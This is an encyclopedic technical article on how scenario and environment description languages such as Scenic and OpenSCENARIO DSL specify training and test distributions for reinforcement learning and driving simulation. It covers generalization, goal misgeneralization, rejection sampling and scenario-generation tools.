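# Scenario and environment description languages: how the distribution of training tasks is written and what it specifies

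## Training tasks as distributions over environments

Scenario and environment description languages are formal languages for describing the situations in which engineers train or test an automated system. Many are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Driving software may train on thousands of simulated junctions and a game-playing agent on thousands of mazes, too many to be practical to draw by hand. Instead, a designer describes the junctions or mazes in general terms, and a computer generates individual ones from the description, usually at random. The description therefore determines how often each kind of situation occurs in training, which partly determines what the agent learns to do.

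### Agents, rewards and returns

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment; a set of actions; a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action; and a reward function, which assigns a number to every step. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

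One run from start to finish is an episode. Its return is the total of the rewards the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and small changes to it matter a lot. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) used γ = 0.999 for CoinRun, a platform game in which a good player needs 50 to 500 steps to reach the only reward. At that setting, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. At γ = 0.99 it would keep less than 1%, and the agent would have little reason to pursue it. Most episodes involve chance, so the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, V(π).

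*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) places an agent in a maze of 8 by 8 cells with a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall changes nothing. Reaching the object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1, and the episode stops after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the object. Without discounting, an agent that arrives on its eleventh step gets a return of zero, and one that never arrives gets −20. The agent learns to take short routes, although the reward doesn't refer to them, because each extra step lowers the return.

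In many tasks the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a self-driving car has cameras and other sensors but no live record of everything happening in the city (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). The model for such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations instead of states and may have to remember earlier observations.

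### From one environment to many levels

Brown and Young generated a new maze for every episode, and a single Markov decision process with one fixed layout does not describe that training. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers supply an environment with some parameters left open. The developer fixes the available actions and the general rules, and a setting θ of the free parameters determines the rest, such as where the walls stand or the monsters start. Each setting gives one level, which is a fully specified decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, describes much the same construction as a contextual Markov decision process, in which θ is called the "context" and can change only between episodes.

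The training distribution, Λ, is the probability with which each level comes up during training. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ. Training then maximises the average of this quantity over levels:

J(π) = E[V(π; θ)], with θ drawn from Λ.

With a finite number of levels, this is the sum of each level's return multiplied by that level's probability. The reward function enters the formula through V. The distribution enters separately, and changing it can change the best policy even if the reward function stays the same. Suppose a generator puts the exit of a maze behind the left-hand door 90% of the time and behind the right-hand door otherwise, and the agent cannot see which. The best policy is to try the left door first, or the right door first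 if the two probabilities are swapped.

If the agent can see the exit, however, walking straight to it is optimal on every level, whatever the probabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the general form of this fact: for a policy that observes the level, the best achievable average return equals the average of the best returns achievable on each level separately. In principle, such an agent faces no trade-off between levels, and the probabilities don't affect which policy is optimal as long as none of them is zero. In practice, they still matter because training time is finite. An agent that meets some kind of level once in a million episodes gets almost no practice on it, and failing there barely lowers its average return.

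### What a task description must fix

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the decisions that must be made before training into two groups. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the transition rule. The task consists of the reward function, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode. Under this division, the distribution of starting states, like the reward, helps define what the agent is supposed to do.

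Azad, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, treat other players' behaviour as part of the transition rule, because for the learner, an opponent stepping in to take the ball is part of how the environment responds to an action. The table below compares their soccer drills with the maze task.

| What the designer must fix | Maze task (Brown and Young) | Soccer drills (Azad and colleagues) |
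|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Agent and goal object somewhere in an 8 × 8 maze | Positions of the ball and of every player |
| Dynamics | Four moves; walls block | Physics and rules of a soccer simulator |
| Behaviour of other agents | None | Scripted moves, such as a zigzag dribble when an opponent comes close |
| Reward | +1 at the object, −0.1 for any other step | +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding |
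| Termination | Object reached, or 200 steps | Goal, ball out of play, or change of possession |
| Probability of each variant | New random maze each episode; the goal object's colour and shape stay constant | Random distances, regions and choices of behaviour |

Designers vary the state and observations more often than the reward and dynamics. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state from level to level, 29 vary what the agent observes, 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to engineering effort, since rearranging objects or recolouring a scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Varying the reward is also harder because the agent then usually needs some indication of the current goal.

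### Why designers write generators

Training on one level or a handful is simpler, but the agent then learns those levels and little else. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) showed this with Procgen, a set of 16 small video games whose levels come from a generator. In one experiment, the agent played levels in a fixed order, always starting at the first and advancing when it succeeded, as in many commercial games. In most of the games it became competent on the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. When the experimenters shuffled the order of the levels, the scores showed that the agent had learned "almost nothing" about levels in general. Procgen's transitions are deterministic, so an agent can succeed on an unchanging level by memorising a series of button presses.

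Preventing this takes many levels. Training sets in the same study ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels, and in almost every game agents strongly overfitted the small ones, scoring much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Closing that gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In the CoinRun experiments, overfitting was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. In many of the Procgen games, past a certain point, more levels also raised the score on the training levels themselves, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The experimenters attribute the improvement to the easy levels in a varied set, which prepare the agent for hard ones.

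To produce 10,000 levels, designers write rules and have a program apply them instead of designing each level individually. This is called procedural generation. The program, called a level generator, must also be designed and can have defects of its own. For example, Procgen's levels are not guaranteed to be solvable, though its developers believe that more than 99% are. Dennis and colleagues say that designing a useful distribution of environments is "error prone" and takes a lot of developers' time.

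### What a description language adds

The most direct way to build a level generator is to write ordinary code inside the simulator and control it with a random seed, a number that determines all the program's random choices, so that the same seed always produces the same level. Procgen works this way. Its seeds identify levels but don't describe them, and *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes the resulting problems. Researchers cannot set the number of lanes in the game Leaper, for example. Levels in the "easy" mode also differ greatly in difficulty, and some are harder than levels in the "hard" mode. Tan and colleagues rewrote the code to expose more than 200 named parameters across the 16 games, including the agent's speed and the size of the visible region, which slowed each simulation step by only about 10%. They acknowledge that so many parameters are awkward to manage and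 that results are harder to compare when every study chooses its own settings.

Named parameters also let a researcher specify what an agent is generalising *to*. Kirk and colleagues point out that with seeds alone, an experimenter can vary the number of training levels but nothing else of interest. In their example, a simulation has adjustable friction and gravity. In some training levels friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has only seen separately, while a test with friction at 0.2 goes outside the training range. A researcher with only a list of seeds could not tell these two tests apart without examining how the generator works.

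Unlike a list of parameters, a description language can also express relations between objects. In the passing drill that comes with the simulator Google Research Football, the code places a player at the coordinates (0.7, 0.0) at the start of every episode. Azad and colleagues rewrote the drill in Scenic, a probabilistic scenario language, with a player standing 5 to 10 metres ahead of the midfielder. The distance changes from episode to episode, but the player always starts ahead of the midfielder.

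Someone who knows soccer can read such a line without ever having seen the simulator's source code. The line is also easy to edit, since widening the range to 3 to 15 metres means changing two numbers. Azad and colleagues also stress that scenario programs can be compared directly, whereas it is hard to judge how different training and test levels are when opaque random code generates both. Parts of a program can also be reused in others, and the soccer work includes a library of ready-made behaviours, such as dribbling to a point and shooting, that later drills can call by name.

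A description of training tasks is still incomplete, because a generator varies only the features its author thought to vary. All other features stay the same on every level, and an agent can come to rely on them without losing any reward.

### What the reward leaves open

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese to illustrate the difficulty. The mouse is correctly rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that just heads for the corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese were always in the corner, both would earn the same reward, and no amount of further training on those mazes would separate them.

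Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this situation generally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Training is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution available for training. They prove that a training method with no preference among fully capable agents may then produce one that pursues the unintended goal on other distributions, with very poor results by the standard of the intended goal. The theorem establishes only that this can happen. How often it does, and which goal the agent learns, depends on the learning system.

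Brown and Young's mazes are an example of that dependence. An agent trained to reach a red cross in a maze with no other object earns the same reward whether it is heading for red things, for crosses, or for any object at all. Brown and Young put their agents into mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, over 276 pairings and 100 episodes per pairing. A single score for each object predicted the preferred one in about 90% of held-out pairings. Shape generally counted for more than colour, although the reward had favoured neither. This is in line with earlier findings about the kind of image-processing network these agents use.

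If two goals require the same behaviour on every level drawn from the generator, the agent cannot learn from the reward which one the designer meant. For example, a designer who wants an agent to seek red objects rather than crosses needs a generator that produces mazes where the red object and the cross are different objects. The same is true for driving software, robots and game players, whatever language their levels are written in.

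## How a Scenic program defines a distribution of scenes and behaviours

Scenic, the language of the rewritten soccer drills, is a probabilistic programming language. Its programs contain random choices, so one program defines a distribution of outputs. Each output is one level, with a fully specified scene and rules for how the other agents in it behave. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced the language for still scenes, mainly to generate images for car detectors. A longer paper, also titled *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), added behaviour over time.

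The motivating example for Scenic is a scene of 12 cars. If a generator draws every position and heading independently and uniformly, some cars face sideways and others overlap. A Scenic program of about 20 lines produces plausible bumper-to-bumper traffic instead.

### A parked car, line by line

The following program, in the syntax of the current version 3, describes a car parked at an angle by the side of a road.

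```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

ego = new Car
place = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Range(-20, 20) deg
parked = new Car left of place by 0.5,
    facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

The first line loads a world model, a library that defines what exists in the simulated world: the class `Car`, the region `road`, and the direction of traffic at each point. Scenic itself contains only general geometry. This library reads road maps in standard formats and isn't tied to one simulator, so the same code can run in the driving simulators CARLA and LGSVL.

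The next line creates the ego, the car from whose viewpoint the scene is defined. It gives no position or heading, so both come from default values in the class, which look roughly like this:

```
class Car:
    position: new Point on road
    parentOrientation: roadDirection at self.position
```

By default, Scenic places a new car at a uniformly random point on the road and makes it face along its lane. It evaluates these defaults separately for each new car. `new Car` can put a car anywhere on the map's roads, and a wide road gets more cars on average than a narrow one of the same length because it has more surface.

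An `OrientedPoint` is a position with a direction but no physical body. `visible curb` is the part of the curb that the ego can see, and Scenic picks a uniformly random point on it, oriented along the road. `Range(-20, 20)` is a uniform distribution between -20 and 20. Scenic also supports normal distributions and weighted lists. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses such ranges for the ego's target speed and braking force.

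A variable holds a single random draw, however often it appears. If `x` is a random number between 0 and 1, the pair `(x, x)` always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. The programmer must make a second draw with `resample(x)` for the pair to fall anywhere in the square. Similarly, two cars that share the variable `tilt` always have the same tilt.

### Specifiers and relative coordinates

The phrases after `new Car` are specifiers. Each one sets some properties of the object and may depend on the values of other properties. For example, `left of place by 0.5` puts the car's right-hand side half a metre from the curb point, so Scenic needs the car's width to compute its centre. The width depends on the vehicle model, which may be random. Scenic works out these dependencies, samples the model first and then places the car. If two specifiers set the same property, or two properties depend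 on each other, Scenic usually reports an error.

The programmer can write specifiers in any order and combine them freely. Adding `with model BUS` to the parked car moves its centre further from the curb with no other change to the code. In an ordinary language, the programmer would have to choose the model, calculate the centre from its width and pass both values on, or write a separate function for every combination of properties.

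Scenic can also specify directions in relative coordinates. On its own, `facing tilt` would point the car within 20° of north. Adding `relative to roadDirection` measures the angle from the road's direction at the car's position, while `relative to ego` would measure it from the ego's heading. Fremont and colleagues point out that "3 m left of the taxi" and "one lane left of the taxi" are different places if the taxi isn't parallel to its lane.

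Designers can also start from a single known scene, such as one recorded on a real road, and vary it. The statement `mutate parked` adds Gaussian noise to the car's position and orientation. According to Scenic's *Syntax Guide*, the default standard deviations are 1 metre in each horizontal direction and 5° of rotation.

### Adding behaviour over time

To make the parked car pull out as the ego approaches, the programmer gives it a behaviour:

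```
behavior PullOut(gap):
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
```

The definition of `parked` then needs one more specifier, `with behavior PullOut(Range(10, 25))`. Scenic divides time into short steps. At each step, every behaviour specifies actions (such as a throttle setting), the simulator advances the world by one step, and Scenic reads back the new positions and speeds. `wait` means taking no action for one step.

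Behaviours can make random choices while the simulation runs. In one of Fremont and colleagues' examples, a car brakes when a pedestrian comes within a certain distance. The behaviour draws that distance once, between 4 and 7 metres, but draws a new braking strength at every step. The varying distance makes some drivers more cautious than others, and the varying strength makes each driver's braking slightly uneven.

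A `try` block lets a programmer add reactions to an existing behaviour without editing it:

```
try:
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Car) < 20:
    do Overtake()
interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 8:
    take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

Scenic checks the interrupt conditions at the start of every step. Later clauses take priority over earlier ones, so a nearby pedestrian interrupts overtaking as well as lane following. When a reaction finishes, the car resumes what it was doing. If one `try` block contains another, the outer block's interrupts take priority. A programmer can therefore take a complicated driving behaviour from a library and add a sudden stop that works whatever the car is doing.

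Behaviours can also have preconditions, which must hold when they start, and invariants, which must hold throughout. For example, lane following requires the car to be on a road. If a requirement isn't met and the program doesn't handle the failure, Scenic discards the simulation.

Other statements constrain how events unfold. `require always` requires a condition to hold at every step, and `require eventually` requires it to hold at one or more steps. For more complicated conditions, a programmer can write a monitor, which runs alongside the simulation and checks it without controlling any agent. Scenic 3.0 (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023, *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*) made many monitors unnecessary by letting `require` accept formulas of linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about sequences of events. A rule about the order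 in which three cars enter an intersection now takes one statement instead of an eight-line monitor. A scenario runs forever unless the user sets a time limit or the program contains a stopping rule such as `terminate when`.

### Combining scenarios

A programmer can name a scenario, give it parameters and use it inside others. Two scenarios can run at the same time or one after the other, and an interrupt can switch between them. A scenario can also override another's settings for as long as it runs, for instance to give the car ahead a more careful behaviour while a parked car pulls out.

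Scenic can also choose between scenarios at random. Fremont and colleagues give an example with a car running a red light, a jaywalker and a parked car, weighted 2, 1 and 1. When all three are possible, Scenic chooses the red-light runner half the time. On a road with no shoulder, the parked car is impossible, so Scenic chooses the red-light runner two thirds of the time. How often each event appears in training therefore depends on both the weights and how many of the map's roads have shoulders.

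### Constraints and conditioning

To define the distribution of scenes, Fremont and colleagues start by ignoring the constraints. Running the program with its random choices then gives every scene s a probability (or, for continuous quantities, a density) p(s), called the prior. The constraints remove every scene that violates them, and the probabilities of the remaining scenes are scaled up to sum to one:

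p(s | C) = p(s) / Z if s meets all the constraints, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the probability that a scene drawn from the prior meets all the constraints. For example, if `x` is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires `x > 0.5`, `x` is then uniform between 0.5 and 1. Here p(s | C) serves as the training distribution Λ.

The statement `require B` is a hard constraint that every scene must meet. A soft constraint, `require[p] B`, makes B hold with probability at least p. According to *Scene Generation*, a page of Scenic's documentation, the tool chooses with probability p to enforce B before it draws a scene, and it keeps that choice until a scene passes. If B would hold in a fraction q of scenes without the constraint, it holds in a fraction p + (1 − p)q of the output. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this is 91%.

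If Scenic made that decision afresh after every rejection, it would reject most draws with B enforced and accept all draws without it, so B would hold in only about 53% of the output. Taken literally, Fremont and colleagues' formal definition describes this procedure, although they say it guarantees that B holds with probability at least p. The tool, as documented, does give that guarantee.

### How a constraint changes the positions of two cars

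Suppose a program places two cars independently and uniformly on a straight road 100 metres long and requires them to be more than 20 metres apart. If the cars are treated as points at positions x and y, the pairs (x, y) that satisfy the constraint form two triangles in the 100 by 100 square of possible positions. Together the triangles have the area of an 80 by 80 square, so a draw satisfies the constraint with probability Z = 0.8² = 0.64.

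The first car's position is no longer uniform. At either end of the road, x rules out only the nearest 20 metres for the other car and leaves 80. Anywhere between 20 and 80 metres, x rules out 20 metres on both sides and leaves 60. Relative to a uniform distribution, the density is therefore:

- at the ends: 0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25
- from 20 to 80 metres: 0.60 / 0.64 ≈ 0.94

In between, it falls linearly. The middle 60 metres of the road now contain the car 56% of the time instead of 60%, and the average gap between the cars rises from 33 metres to 47. The programmer wrote only a uniform distribution and a minimum distance, but together they produce a non-uniform distribution of positions that isn't written anywhere in the program.

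The parked-car program has a similar effect. In Fremont and colleagues' driving scenes, a car's whole body must be on the road. A parked car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide, with its centre 1.5 metres from a straight curb, has a corner over the curb once its tilt exceeds about 14°. Scenic would reject such scenes, so tilts between 14° and 20° would never appear, although the program lists them as equally likely. Constraints can also change the distribution of properties they don't directly restrict. In dense traffic, a long vehicle is more likely than a short one to overlap its neighbours, so a program that chooses vehicle models uniformly produces fewer long vehicles than a uniform choice would give.

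### Rejection sampling and pruning

Scenic generates scenes by rejection sampling. It draws a scene from the prior, checks the constraints and starts again if any of them fails. This gives exactly the right distribution and works with constraints of any complexity. On average it takes 1/Z draws, which is about 1.6 for the two cars. The cost can rise quickly, however, as the same 100-metre road shows when more cars must all be more than 20 metres apart:

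| Cars | Share of draws that survive | Average draws per scene |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2.56% | 39 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,125 |
| 6 | 0 | never succeeds |

No scene with six cars can satisfy the constraint, so pure rejection sampling would run forever. By default, Scenic stops after a fixed number of attempts.

In practice, Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts and produced a scene within a few seconds. They also reduce the number of attempts by pruning, which removes parts of the map where a scene is certain to fail before any sampling starts. They describe four methods:

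- **Containment.** If a car must fit on the road, its centre cannot be too close to the edge. On a road 8 metres wide, a car 2 metres wide can only have its centre in the middle 6 metres, so Scenic needn't try the rest.
- **Orientation.** Suppose two cars must face each other within 30 metres. Scenic keeps only those stretches of road that have another stretch, with traffic in roughly the opposite direction, within that distance.
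- **Size.** A group of cars side by side needs a certain width. Scenic removes the parts of narrow roads that are too far from any other road for the group to fit.
- **Reachability.** A car that must enter an intersection within 5 seconds and cannot exceed 12 metres per second must start within 60 metres of it.

Pruning could cut the number of samples by a factor of 3 or more. It leaves the final distribution unchanged because it removes only positions that the constraints would have rejected. Scenic can prune in this way partly because it does not let an `if` statement outside a behaviour depend on a random value, so the tool can work out how the random quantities are related before it draws any of them. Scenic's current documentation lists only the containment and relative-heading pruning methods as active.

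### Defaults and unstated choices

A short Scenic program relies on many decisions made in its world model. In the one that Fremont and colleagues wrote for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a car is equally likely to be any of 13 models, its colour follows real-world statistics, and rain is less likely than sunshine. A program that doesn't specify the weather will therefore tend to produce more sunny scenes than rainy ones, and a driving agent trained on it would get less practice in the rain.

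By default, Scenic rejects scenes in which objects overlap or extend outside the workspace. Before version 3, it also rejected scenes containing any object that the ego couldn't see. The release notes list the removal of this rule among the changes that can break old programs. For example, a program that creates an ego and a second car with no stated position used to always place that car in view of the ego, but can now place it on the other side of the city. Researchers rerunning an old program can use a compatibility mode that restores the earlier meaning of several constructs.

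Scenic's geometry also imposes hidden constraints. Scenic 2 was two-dimensional and treated every object as a rectangular box. It counted a robot vacuum cleaner under a table as a collision, so it could never generate such a scene. Scenic 3 represents objects by their actual three-dimensional shapes and checks whether those shapes touch. These checks take a lot of computation, but Vin and colleagues report that shortcuts for simple cases make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

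Version 3 also changed how Scenic decides whether an object is visible. It traces rays from the viewer to the object, whereas earlier versions checked only whether the corners of the object's box lay within the viewer's field of view. They ignored anything in between, so a car behind a building could count as visible. In one of Vin and colleagues' programs, a crossing car must stay hidden behind buildings until it is within 75 metres of the ego. The old check would have labelled the car as visible in some images where buildings hid it.

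Adding a third dimension also required new rules for combining specifiers. To put one car 10 metres ahead of another on an uneven mountain road, a programmer needs `ahead of` to set the distance and `on` to keep the car on the surface. Scenic 2 would have reported an error because both specifiers set the position. In Scenic 3, `ahead of` sets the position and `on` then projects it down onto the road. If two specifiers could each set the orientation, fixed priorities determine which one does.

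### Parameters controlled by a search tool

A programmer can let VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems that use machine learning, control some of the random quantities in a Scenic program instead of giving them fixed distributions. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes falsification, a systematic search for situations in which a system violates its specification, as one of the toolkit's main uses.

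In the parked-car program, the programmer would replace `Range(10, 25)`, the distance at which the car pulls out, with `VerifaiRange(10, 25)`. According to Scenic's documentation, VerifAI then chooses this value before Scenic draws anything else. By default it uses a Halton sequence, which spreads values across the range more evenly than independent random draws do.

The user can instead select cross-entropy sampling and give each simulation a score, such as the smallest distance between the two cars. After each run, VerifAI uses the score to adjust its distribution, which comes to concentrate on values that produce low scores, in this case near-collisions. The programmer can specify the starting distribution, such as a normal distribution around 15 metres, but the final one depends on the ego's weaknesses, so the same program would produce a different distribution with a better driver. The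 code still shows the range of possible values, but no longer how likely each one is.

### Cost, simulators and guessed probabilities

Rejection wastes the most computation when a constraint concerns events during the simulation, because a long run can fail at the end and be discarded. Scenic doesn't model the physics that connects an agent's actions to their effects, so it generally has to run the simulation to find out whether a car will ever reach an intersection.

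The way Scenic retries rejected simulations can also affect the distribution. Earlier versions tried up to 100 simulations from the same starting scene by default, whereas version 3 runs one and then needs a new scene. A starting scene that leads to a valid simulation 10% of the time would almost always get into the data with 100 tries, but only 10% of the time with one, as the definition of conditioning requires.

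Whether an episode satisfies such a constraint can also depend on the agent being trained. If a program requires the ego to eventually enter an intersection, Scenic discards every episode in which the ego stops before reaching it. An agent trained only on the accepted episodes would never learn what happens when it stops.

Every program also depends on its simulator and world model. *GzScenic* (2021), which connects Scenic to the robot simulator Gazebo, notes that someone must define a model for every entity that can appear in a scene. Errors in the world model become errors in the distribution. *Grand Theft Auto V* provides no usable road map, so Fremont and colleagues reconstructed one from a bird's-eye picture of the game world. Because the map was imperfect, some scenes had cars on sidewalks and medians, which the researchers had to remove by hand. Even with a perfect map, the same program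 can produce different outcomes in two simulators if their cars brake differently.

Many of the probabilities in Scenic programs are guesses. Scenic can use distributions learned from data, such as measured distances between cars, but doesn't require them. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a program for bumper-to-bumper traffic that draws the gaps between cars from a specific distribution and chooses the location uniformly from all the three-lane roads in a city. Real traffic jams are not spread evenly over a city's roads. A uniform choice is convenient when the true frequencies are unknown, but it still assumes how often the agent will meet each situation, and it looks the same in the code as a measured distribution.

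## Driving scenario languages that state constraints without probabilities

A Scenic program gives each random quantity a distribution, even if the distribution is only a guess. Carmakers and their suppliers also use languages in which a file lists the conditions a driving scenario must meet, but usually not how likely each version of the scenario is. The main example is OpenSCENARIO DSL (domain-specific language). ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, publishes it alongside an older format, OpenSCENARIO XML.

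### Four levels of detail

Engineers in this field describe scenarios at four levels of detail. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this scheme to the research project PEGASUS. The table applies it to a cut-in, in which a car from another lane moves in front of the ego vehicle.

| Level | How it describes the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | In ordinary language: "a car cuts in front of the ego" |
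| Abstract | As formal conditions: the car starts in a neighbouring lane and ends ahead of the ego in the ego's lane, on any road with at least two lanes |
| Logical | With ranges: on a particular road, the car moves in 5 to 15 metres ahead |
| Concrete | With fixed values: on that road, the car moves in 8 metres ahead |

In ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction*, one scenario is more concrete than another if it allows only a subset of the other's situations. Someone has to narrow an abstract scenario before a simulator can run it. ASAM points out that no finite list of logical scenarios can replace an abstract one, because even a single map offers endless combinations of locations, speeds and timings. Ranges can also include impossible combinations. For example, a car that drives at 5 km/h for 2 seconds covers about 2.8 metres, but a separate range for distance would include other values.

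### A script and a set of conditions

An OpenSCENARIO XML file is close to a script, listing the vehicles and a series of events, each with a trigger and an action. In a cut-in, the other car might start 10 metres behind the ego vehicle in the left lane and change lanes once it is 8 metres ahead. ASAM (2026) recommends XML mainly for predictable, highly precise scenarios, and OpenSCENARIO DSL for large-scale testing. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, estimate that a scenario takes about 150 to 300 lines of XML but only 20 to 50 lines of DSL.

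The same manoeuvre could look like this in the DSL:

```
scenario traffic.cut_in:
    ego: vehicle
    other: vehicle

    do parallel(overlap: equal, duration: [4s..10s]):
        ego.drive()
        other.drive() with:
            lane(side: left, side_of: ego, at: start)
            position(distance: [5m..20m], behind: ego, at: start)
            lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
            position(distance: [5m..15m], ahead_of: ego, at: end)
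```

`parallel` with `overlap: equal` makes both cars' actions start and end together. The other car begins one lane to the left, 5 to 20 metres behind the ego. Between 4 and 10 seconds later, it is in the ego's lane and 5 to 15 metres ahead. The file leaves open the road, the weather, the vehicle types, both cars' speeds, when the other car changes lanes and how sharply it steers. It gives no probabilities for these or for the values within its ranges.

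It also leaves open which car changes lanes. If the ego moves left and falls in behind the other car, the run satisfies every condition, even though neither car has cut in. Bartocci and colleagues found a similar case with an overtaking scenario, where their tool produced a run in which the slower car moved into the overtaking lane behind the car that had just passed it. They ruled this out by adding a condition that the slower car stay in its lane.

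ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, a chapter of version 2.0 of the standard, defines the meaning of a DSL file as a set of traces. A trace records every vehicle's state over time, and the file either accepts or rejects it. Acceptance is separate from passing a test, so an accepted trace may contain a collision, which counts as a failure of the ego vehicle. In one example, a car must go from a standstill to 10 km/h. The file accepts a trace in which the car exceeds 10 km/h or rolls backwards along the way, provided it reaches 10 km/h in time.

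The standard deliberately doesn't define how a tool should find accepted traces. According to ASAM, some users may need only one trace, while others want a representative variety or a selection that quickly reaches a coverage goal. Correct implementations of the DSL therefore only have to produce traces from the same set, whereas correct implementations of Scenic should draw scenes from the same distribution if they use the same world model.

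### From conditions to a simulation

RoadLogic, the tool that Bartocci and colleagues built, is open source and generates simulations from DSL files in four steps:

1. It parses the file and turns it into an automaton, a diagram of stages joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a condition, such as "the other car is ahead of the ego".
2. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into equal steps. A solver then looks for a sequence of moves that meets the conditions in order. The solver uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming that searches for sets of facts consistent with a list of rules. Additional rules forbid collisions, stopping on the road and changing lanes twice in quick succession.
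3. A motion planner drives each simulated car through the resulting waypoints. From the safe and physically possible paths, it picks the one with the lowest cost, where risk and abrupt movements typically raise the cost.
4. A monitor compares the recorded run with the automaton. If they don't match, RoadLogic discards the run and makes a new plan.

Several of these steps favour some valid scenes over others. The solver extends the plan one time step at a time until it finds a solution, so its first plan is among the shortest possible. The motion planner then favours smooth, low-risk driving. The DSL file does not specify either preference.

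Bartocci and colleagues tested RoadLogic on seven specifications, including car following, a lane change and several kinds of overtaking. They generated 10 simulations from each, in most cases within minutes, and all 70 met their specification. But simulations from the same specification were very similar, because the solver usually makes a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one.

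To get more variety, Bartocci and colleagues drew parameters such as the starting distances at random before each call to the solver, and generated 50 simulations per specification. The results varied much more, but some runs violated their specification and others timed out. Timeouts were especially common when the car being overtaken had to keep its lane. For some specifications the runs still clustered, which they attribute to the tool processing the parameters in alphanumerical order. They measured variety by comparing which road cells the vehicles occupied, which can miss differences in speed.

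Gamage and Gamage's compiler translates a DSL file into a behaviour tree without using a solver. The tree is a hierarchy of actions and conditions that runs step by step in CARLA. In their example, a truck starts 5 metres behind the ego in the lane to its right and drives about 20 km/h faster. It cuts in once it is 10 metres ahead, then slows down. The file gives all these values, so it is almost a concrete scenario and leaves the compiler few choices.

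The compiler still has to choose how to run the parts of the language that allow more than one behaviour. The DSL's `one_of` block accepts a trace if at least one of several alternatives occurs. The CARLA compiler runs the alternatives together and ends the block when one succeeds, which favours the alternative that finishes soonest. A different tool could pick one at random.

Even a single word in a scenario file can leave a lot unspecified. *OSC2Runner* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) describes a fuller version of the compiler, in which a file can request either `smooth` or `asap` braking. The compiler, rather than the scenario file, sets the limit of 2.5 m/s² on `smooth` braking. A car travelling at 80 km/h on a dry road needed 95.2 metres to stop with `smooth` braking and 28.3 metres with `asap`.

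The evidence for the CARLA compilers is narrower than the evidence for RoadLogic. The original paper has a checklist of supported features and one detailed demonstration. *OSC2Runner* adds measurements from two case studies, including a 100-millisecond delay between one vehicle's signal and the other's reaction. Neither paper reports a success rate over a set of specifications. Gamage and Gamage list pedestrians' intentions, right of way at intersections and probabilistic weather among the areas that need more work.

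### Solving again while the ego drives

RoadLogic plans every vehicle's movements, including the ego's. In training, the agent drives the ego and may brake or change lanes in a way that makes the planned cut-in impossible. ASAM recognizes that a vehicle under test can cause a trace to violate the file's constraints.

Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, deal with this by solving the constraints repeatedly during the simulation. A language model translates a written description into constraints. Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, then finds values for the other vehicle's starting position, speeds and accelerations, and updates them as the ego moves. In one scenario, the other car must turn into a driveway 50 metres ahead of the ego. It turned while the ego was still far away when its plan was fixed, but waited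 for the ego to approach when the constraints were solved repeatedly.

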